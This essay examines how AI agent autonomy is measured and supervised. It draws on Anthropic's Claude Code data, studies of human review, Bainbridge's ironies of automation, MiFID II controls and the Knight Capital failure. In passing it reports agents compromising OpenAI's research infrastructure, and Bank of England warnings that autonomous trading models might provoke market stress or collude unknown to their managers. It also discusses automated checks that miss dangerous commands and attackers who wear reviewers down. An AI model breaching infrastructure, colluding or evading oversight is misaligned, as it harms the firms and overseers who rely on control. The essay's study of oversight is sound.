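*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) draws on two sources. One is Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where Anthropic can follow a session from the first instruction to the last. The other is its public API, the interface through which thousands of customers run their own agents on Claude models. The API covers more kinds of work, but Anthropic sees only individual *tool calls* there, such as running a piece of code or sending an email, and can't join them into sessions. If the café firm's purchasing agent ran on Claude through the API, its price checks and orders would appear in the data as unconnected tool calls.

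Anthropic measured the length of each *turn* in Claude Code, which begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by a person. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the longest turns, a tiny share of the total, got longer. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, nearly doubled from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly.

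The longest turns lengthened smoothly across model releases. Anthropic infers that growing trust and more ambitious tasks probably contributed, and that people give its models less autonomy than the models could handle. When Anthropic's own employees used the agent, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These figures fit Anthropic's view, but interventions would also have fallen if the agent had improved.

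Turn length is only a rough measure of autonomy, as Anthropic accepts, because a faster agent finishes the same work sooner. One mode of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 produces output 2.5 times as fast. If an agent spent all its time producing output, this mode would shorten a 45-minute turn to 18 minutes with no change in what the agent could decide.

### Why approvals and interruptions can rise together

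At the time of the study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

These results can both be true because someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one when the agent asks, and so rarely has to interrupt. Once the agent stops asking, interrupting it is the main way to correct it mid-task. Suppose the café's manager approves all 30 of the agent's orders each week in January and cancels none. By June, the manager lets orders through without approval and cancels one a week. A measure that counted only approvals would rate the agent fully autonomous in June, while one that counted only interruptions would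 rate it less autonomous than in January. Adding the two shows interventions falling from 30 a week to one, which is closer to the truth, but it gives a quick approval of a milk order the same weight as stopping a fraud.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users haven't necessarily given up oversight, since they still step in. This is plausible, though they may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. An interruption is weak evidence that an agent was about to do harm, because people interrupt for various reasons. In 32% of cases they were supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% they had enough help to carry on by themselves.

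On the API, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude labelled the calls and sometimes marked a person as involved when none was. The whole study is weakened by its reliance on one company examining its own product, largely through its own model's judgements, and privacy rules prevented its staff from checking the underlying data by hand. Programming is also unusually easy to supervise, since anyone can run the code and see whether it works, while the café's manager has no such test for coffee beans.

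Counting interventions also misses much of what supervisors do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026), a study of developers who use software agents, identifies at least four forms of oversight: setting controls in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it works, and reviewing the result. The café's $500 limit is a control set in advance, and the manager's lunchtime reading of the log is a review, but neither counts as an approval or interruption.

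Autonomy can also be measured by who makes the decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. The café firm divides its purchasing similarly, deciding that the cafés need cups and letting the agent decide where to buy them. A prompt from an expert set off about 12 actions on average, compared with about five for a novice, so the same agent can look more independent when it works for someone who gives better instructions.

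Product settings matter at least as much. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), since 14 August 2026 new sessions on most individual and team plans have run without requiring approval before each action. An automated check reviews actions instead and blocks risky ones. In October the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. A new user who has never opened the settings will now count as approving nothing, which is little evidence that they trust the agent. The change supports Feng and colleagues' view that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability.

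### An agent that stops to ask

On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The common reasons, with invented equivalents for the café's agent, were these:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops | What the café's agent might ask |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Cheap cups on Friday or dearer ones today? |
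| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Did Wednesday's delivery arrive? |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | What is a "reasonable" price? |
| To get missing passwords or access | 12% | Can I have a login for this supplier? |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | May I pay $540 for cups? |

If autonomy means working without human oversight, each of these stops lowers the agent's autonomy. Anthropic uses the word this way when it describes Claude as limiting its own autonomy.

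Logs record the first and fourth questions only as stops, but the range criterion depends on whether the agent needed the answers. Without a login, the agent can't order from that supplier on its own, so the fourth question counts against its range. If the agent could have chosen well between Friday's cups and today's without asking, the first question shows caution rather than a gap in what it can handle.

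Anthropic also remarks that stopping to ask is "itself a form of agency", since the agent could have carried on. But Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, so the habit came from its maker and may not show that Claude meets the self-government criterion.

Under the stress criterion, a stop counts as a success if the firm could foresee it and the agent stays within its limits while it waits. The last row of the table is the clearest case, and it accounts for only about one stop in nine. The study also compared simple tasks with complex ones, which is not the same as testing stress. The café firm would want to know whether its agent asks more questions when the price feed freezes, but these data show only that it might ask more when the shopping list is complicated. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The Princeton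 tests give some support to that warning, because the most accurate agent in them was hardly better than chance at telling its likely failures from its successes.

### Bainbridge's ironies

A question from an agent protects the firm only if somebody can answer it well. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why this is hard, writing about industrial plants with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers who consider people unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, which often includes taking over when something goes wrong.

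An operator who only monitors a machine is badly prepared to take over from it. Skills fade without use, so after years of watching, even an experienced operator may no longer be good at running the process by hand. Yet a takeover usually means that the process is already in trouble and needs more skill than normal. The operator also has to understand what the process is currently doing, which takes time. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early for this reason.

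Constant watching doesn't solve the problem. Vigilance experiments showed that even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention to a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a firm uses a computer because it decides better than people do, a person has no good way to judge whether a given decision is right. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the most spending on training.

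After an agent has done all the buying for a year, the café's manager may no longer know what cups cost. When the agent asks on Thursday whether $540 is acceptable, the manager may have to guess. Unlike a 1983 control panel, the agent can explain the situation in plain language, but then the manager is relying on the agent's account, which may be based on Wednesday's prices.

Bainbridge also argued that "automatic systems should fail obviously". A controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. The degraded mode that Goujon recommends, in which an agent keeps working with reduced powers, has the same problem. The café's agent could go on buying milk after its price feed failed, but it should tell the manager at once that the feed is down.

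*Ironies of Automation* gives reasons to expect poor supervision, but people also solve problems that no designer foresaw. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises engineers for treating variation in human performance as a liability, and argues that training, procedures and automation would rarely work without that variation. For example, a manager who borrows 200 cups from the bakery next door usefully departs from procedure. Bainbridge could agree, since she complained that automation takes away the practice such people need.

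### How well people review an agent's work

Experiments with AI agents have found something close to what Bainbridge predicted. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people were given programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code, code with a defect that made the checks fail, or code with a silent defect that passed them. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the silent ones while feeling highly confident. Some ran general checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and others misread evidence of it. At the cafés, a feed that keeps returning Wednesday's prices is a silent failure, unlike a declined card, which is visible.

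Anthropic ran a larger test before it changed Claude Code's default. An outside firm recruited 1,053 paid testers and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Requiring human approval as well would have stopped only six more, for a total of 943, or 89.6%.

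Catch rates like these affect how much protection an approver gives. The manager who caught 95% of the erratic agent's attempts to break a limit let only two through in 100 bad days. A manager who caught 13.6% would let about 35 through.

The testers may have been less careful than most owners would be, because they weren't working on their own code. Anthropic also had a product decision to justify. It reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, but most requests probably concern harmless commands, so a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Users chose which mode to run, though, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts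 that the automated check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he points out that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation that it resists hidden malicious instructions.

Reviewers outside the laboratory also become more lenient. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that agents had submitted to public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The researchers think habit is the most likely explanation, but they had no direct measure of the code's quality. The agents received updates during the period,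 so their code may have improved, which would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments.

Some failures of human review come from the approval requests themselves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request told them too little (some reports had both problems). For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine but doesn't show what the file will do.

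People seem to pay more attention when an agent asks them to approve something larger. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. Many of those rejections may be a matter of taste, but users are evidently reading the plans. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites several companies on this problem, including Microsoft, which argues that only uncertain or high-impact actions should go to a person. It also cites Google DeepMind's warning that attackers may try to wear reviewers down. A hostile seller could make the café's agent request approval for 40 harmless changes to delivery times, then for a new bank account.

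### When a person can still limit the loss

Supervisors do better when they can see the problem and have time to act. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared agents alone, people alone, and people supervising an agent on 16 kinds of manipulative web design, such as a pre-ticked box or a cost revealed late. The agents often missed the manipulation, and even when they noticed it, they tended to put finishing the task first. Supervisors could watch, override and resume the agent, which helped it avoid more of the manipulative designs. Supervising also narrowed people's attention and added to their mental load, and some designs still fooled the person and agent together. The agents tested are now old, but the study is direct evidence that oversight can help against a hostile counterparty.

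People also help agents finish ordinary work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites research in which agents performed better when they collaborated with a user, real or simulated. At OpenAI, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). The figure doesn't show how many of those tasks would have failed without help, but it suggests that people don't mostly hinder agents.

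Stopping an agent can limit damage even after a failure. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, which closed off that route to further harm. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions.

How much a stop can save depends on speed. Bainbridge thought manual shutdown workable if a process can run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. For failures that take only seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the cost of failure unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process. For a purchasing agent, her point comes down to simple arithmetic:

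loss before the stop ≈ spending per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to act)

Suppose the café's agent starts placing a bad $500 order every ten minutes, or $50 a minute. A manager who notices after half an hour and takes five minutes to stop it limits the loss to about $1,750. If the agent places an order every three seconds, the whole $20,000 is gone in two minutes, before the manager can use the off-switch. Adding agents makes this worse, because the same manager has more activity to watch. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that reviewers can fall behind in this way long before any particular failure gets through.

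Training can improve the manager's chances with slower failures. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that supervisors regularly do the underlying task without AI and rotate between tasks. It also recommends that nobody who benefits from an approval should give it. Bainbridge had already suggested a short period of manual control in every shift. The café's manager could order supplies by hand one day a month to at least stay familiar with the price of cups.

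A daily spending cap of $1,500 protects the firm from fast or silent failures better than a tired reviewer does, provided the payment system enforces it. The manager is still needed for decisions the cap doesn't settle, such as whether the cafés should pay triple for cups or serve drinks in mugs until Monday. If the agent asks the manager only about decisions like that, the manager is much more likely to read the questions.

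## How financial and AI law uses both criteria

Since January 2018, *Directive 2014/65/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), usually called MiFID II, has required trading firms in the EU to combine enforced limits with human supervisors. Whether its special rules for trading software apply to a firm depends on how much people intervene, but the rules mostly cover how the software behaves under stress.

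### Trading with "limited or no human intervention"

Article 4 of MiFID II sets two conditions for *algorithmic trading*, and the FCA, the UK's financial conduct regulator, repeats them in its glossary. A computer algorithm must determine individual parameters of an order, such as whether to place it, when, at what price and for what quantity, and it must do so with "limited or no human intervention". Systems that only pass orders on to an exchange or confirm them don't count.

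The condition about parameters works like the discretion requirement that would exclude a thermostat. A limit order alone is not algorithmic trading, because the investor chooses the price limit and the quantity. A program that monitors the market and sets the terms of an order, such as buying 100 shares at $49.70, meets this condition.

Because "limited" intervention is vague, the EU defined it in a further rule. The UK kept that rule after Brexit, and its version appears in Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading*. Intervention counts as limited or absent if an automated system makes decisions at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing orders, according to parameters set beforehand. Read literally, the rule could cover a program that sets an order's price even if a trader then approves it. The legal test may therefore include some systems that score low on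 the absence criterion.

The FCA's *high-frequency algorithmic trading technique* defines high-frequency trading more narrowly. Orders must be placed "without human intervention for individual trades or orders", and the trading must involve a high rate of messages and infrastructure that reduces delays, such as computers housed next to the exchange's own. Firms that trade this way have extra duties, including keeping time-ordered records of all their orders. These duties apply partly because people are less involved, but also because the trading is so fast.

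### What a trading firm has to test

Article 17 of MiFID II requires firms that use algorithmic trading to have resilient systems with enough capacity, set trading limits, and prevent erroneous orders and behaviour that could contribute to a disorderly market. Firms must also test and monitor their systems and plan for failures, though the article doesn't require a person to approve each order. A 2022 directive tied these duties to the EU's newer rules on digital resilience, which have applied since January 2025, but left the requirements on limits and erroneous orders in place.

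The European Commission's technical standard, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), sets out the practical details. Article 5, which also appears in the FCA's copy of the regulation, requires a firm to have a clear method for developing and testing an algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it. Someone chosen by senior management must also authorise the deployment or update. The firm runs the tests away from live trading. They should ensure that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways, that it keeps working effectively in stressed markets, and that the firm can switch it off in those markets if necessary.

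Article 8 requires firms to launch the algorithm with limits on how many financial instruments it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up, and how many trading venues it uses. Together these limits form an operating envelope. A cautious firm might start with ten stocks on one exchange and orders of no more than €50,000 each.

Every year the firm assesses itself, and the European Commission makes stress testing part of that assessment in Article 10. The firm has to check that its systems and controls can withstand heavier order flows or market stress, and one of the required tests uses a simple formula:

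messages in the test = 2 × highest number of messages in the previous six months

If a firm's busiest day in the previous six months brought 4 million messages, it could test its systems with 8 million. It must also run a similar test with twice its highest trading volume. The formula makes the test easy to check, but because it uses recent activity, a firm that has had six calm months faces a milder test even if markets are about to become turbulent.

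Article 12 requires a *kill function*. The firm must be able to cancel immediately "any or all of its unexecuted orders" on every venue it is connected to, including orders from its traders and clients. It must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel one faulty program's orders and leave the rest alone. The function can't reverse completed trades.

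Other controls are automatic. Article 15 requires checks on the price, value and volume of orders before they reach the market. It also requires a *throttle*, which counts how often a strategy has executed and disables the system after a preset number. The system stays off until a designated employee turns it on again. At the cafés, a throttle set at five orders would have allowed only five of the 40 orders of $500, for a total of $2,500. This division of work is sensible because the software stops immediately and a person has time to decide whether to restart it.

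Article 16 also requires human oversight. The trader in charge and the firm's risk staff must monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a relevant event.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of trading software that nobody stopped in time. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight used an automated router, a program that sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had filled each customer's order. In late July, Knight installed new code on the router so that it could join a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work.

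The eighth server still contained Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using years earlier. The new code reused a software flag that had once activated Power Peg, so orders with that flag started the old function when they reached the eighth server. An earlier software change had also disconnected the count used to stop Power Peg. The router was therefore "unable to recognize when orders had been filled", according to CLMR's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*, and kept sending more.

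In about 45 minutes, Knight Capital's router sent some four million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013). Knight traded more than 397 million shares, was left with unwanted positions worth several billion dollars, and lost about $10 million for every minute the router ran.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them. Once the orders began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This made things worse because it started the old function on those servers too.

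The day before, Knight's router would have scored high on the absence criterion, since no one approved its individual orders. That score would have shown that nobody would catch bad orders before they reached the market, though not that anything was wrong. The router's range covered large volumes on many exchanges, but only for one narrow job. It had no self-government, because Knight had set its purpose.

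The stress criterion would have been more useful, but only with the right test. Judging by its past record, the router would have seemed very predictable. A test with twice the usual messages might also have missed the fault, since the problem was an old function on one server. To find the fault by testing, Knight would have had to test the router after a botched update, or test the exact software on all eight servers.

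On 31 July, Knight could have found out that nothing would stop its router if nobody stepped in, even without foreseeing the fault. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million position limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that Knight's risk-monitoring tool was not linked to its order entry, so orders didn't stop when the firm passed its preset capital thresholds. Knight ended up with long positions of about $3.5 billion in some shares and short positions of about $3.15 billion in others. If these positions had grown steadily, they would have passed $2 million in about a second.

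Knight paid $12 million to settle the case. The SEC (2013) objected to Knight's inadequate safeguards and its failure to review its controls properly, rather than to software placing orders without approval. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* draws several lessons from the order, including that brokers need controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

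The European rules, which came later and didn't apply to Knight, contain such a control. A kill function would have helped only partly, because most of the damage came from orders that had already become trades. A throttle on repeated executions could have disabled the router before the staff understood what was happening.

### Autonomy, oversight and robustness in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is better evidence of what lawmakers mean by "autonomous" than MiFID II, whose definition of algorithmic trading doesn't include the word. Article 3 of the Act defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". Recital 12, in the explanatory text before the articles, explains autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and an ability to operate without human intervention. This meaning of autonomy matches the absence criterion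 and doesn't require the system to behave well.

"Varying levels" of autonomy is an easy requirement to meet, though, and autonomy distinguishes between systems much less than it does in trading law. An AI system must also infer from its inputs how to produce outputs such as recommendations or decisions. Most of the heavier duties depend on what the system is used for. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, but not buying paper cups or trading shares. The café's purchasing agent would therefore count as an AI system, but the duties for high-risk systems wouldn't apply to it.

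For high-risk systems, the Act treats human oversight and robustness as separate duties. Under Article 14, developers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers should be able to understand the system's limits, notice signs of malfunction, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. They should also remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The oversight measures must fit the system's risks, context and level of autonomy.

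This last requirement would make little sense if autonomy meant the absence of all oversight, since a highly autonomous system would have no overseers. Recital 12 avoids the problem by referring to human involvement and intervention instead of oversight.

Article 15 comes closer to the stress criterion. High-risk systems must perform consistently throughout their lifecycle and be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when they interact with people or other systems. They must also resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour, for instance through manipulated inputs. The article doesn't set a numerical test like MiFID II's doubling of messages, so developers have more freedom to decide what to test.

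These duties are not yet in force. They were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses, but according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk rules. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery.

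| | Trading law | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a system under the rules | An algorithm sets parameters of orders with limited or no human intervention | Some autonomy and an ability to infer, plus a high-risk use for the main duties |
| Duties about behaviour under stress | Tests in stressed markets, twice the peak volume, automatic limits | Consistent performance and resilience to faults and attacks |
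| Duties about people | Real-time monitoring, a kill function, a person to restart a disabled system | People who can understand, override and stop the system |

### What supervisors expect of newer agents

Both laws leave open how to test an agent that can affect the stress it faces. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), its Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, warned that trading models with more autonomy might learn that they can profit from stress events and act to make them more likely. They could also learn to collude without their managers intending it or knowing about it. The warning was about a possible future, since autonomous trading models did not appear to be widely used at the time.

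The warning points to a gap in ordinary stress tests, which check how an agent responds to stress but not whether it causes stress. A trading agent that kept to its limits and made money through 100 simulated crashes would pass, but the result wouldn't show whether the agent would help cause a crash. To find out, testers would need to simulate a market in which the agent's orders move prices, then check whether crashes become more frequent when the agent is present.

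Tests of single agents can also miss what happens when many act together. In April 2026, the Bank of England told members of parliament that it was using scenario analysis and simulations to study AI risks, with a focus on "herding" (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). In its November assessment, the Financial Policy Committee considered how markets might react when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

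Supervisors don't expect people to approve everything that such agents do. In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, discussed agents that trade in markets and transact for consumers and merchants. The blog post *Agents of Change, Indeed* by rationals quotes her as calling it unrealistic to rely on "a human in the loop for all agent actions". It also quotes her suggestion that regulators consider circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. This would extend the kill function from one firm to all firms, though stopping a market also traps people with good reasons to sell.

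Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, gave more weight to human control in a speech in Zurich on 9 November 2026. He asked for "more extensive model testing" before and after release and better incident reporting, according to LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause 'bubble' to burst*. EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that he also thought testing might reveal a need for more ways for people to intervene, and that he argued public confidence depends on reliable human intervention.

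The FCA also asks for both. In October 2026 it told firms to have human oversight of their AI systems, with senior managers personally responsible, and to stress-test the systems and plan for failure, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, cited in the same article, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Most of these uses therefore involve more human control than the unsupervised trading that worries the Bank.

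### Who falls under the rules and what they must prove

In trading law, whether software works without human oversight helps determine which firms the rules cover, and much of what those firms must prove concerns how their software behaves under stress. The two criteria can't swap roles. If the rules covered only software that stays predictable under stress, they would not have covered Knight's router on the morning it went wrong, and a firm could escape regulation by building worse software. It would be just as odd to let a firm pass its annual assessment by proving that nobody ever intervenes.

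A test based on human intervention also has a practical advantage at the first stage, because a regulator can apply it before anything has gone wrong by looking at how the firm generates its orders. The firm then has to test whether the software stays predictable, which is harder to determine. This resembles the distinction between defining autonomy and deciding when to permit it, except that a trading firm mostly tests and authorises its own algorithms.

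These laws are only modest evidence of what "autonomous" means, because lawmakers often define terms for convenience, MiFID II does not use the word, and in the AI Act a system's use matters more than its autonomy. They do show that a law can cover unsupervised systems and require good behaviour from them without making good behaviour part of the definition.

The division isn't complete, because both laws also require human oversight. Someone who favours the stress criterion could object that if a firm has proved its software behaves predictably under stress, paying people to watch it seems wasteful, particularly since human reviewers often miss problems and Knight's staff made theirs worse.

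The best reason to keep human oversight duties is that stress tests cover only the stresses somebody foresaw, while a person can notice a problem nobody anticipated. Testing at twice the highest volume of the past six months relies on a guess about the future, and a single mistake at Knight turned each customer order into almost 19,000 orders. The Bank of England adds that AI models may have particular difficulty responding to unprecedented shocks. Testers are also least likely to have simulated those shocks.

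This argument supports having people who can stop a system and decide what happens next more than having them approve every order. For fast failures, automatic limits still have to act first, as they failed to do at Knight. But even if those limits had worked perfectly, someone would still have had to work out why the router had stopped and what to do with the shares it had already bought.
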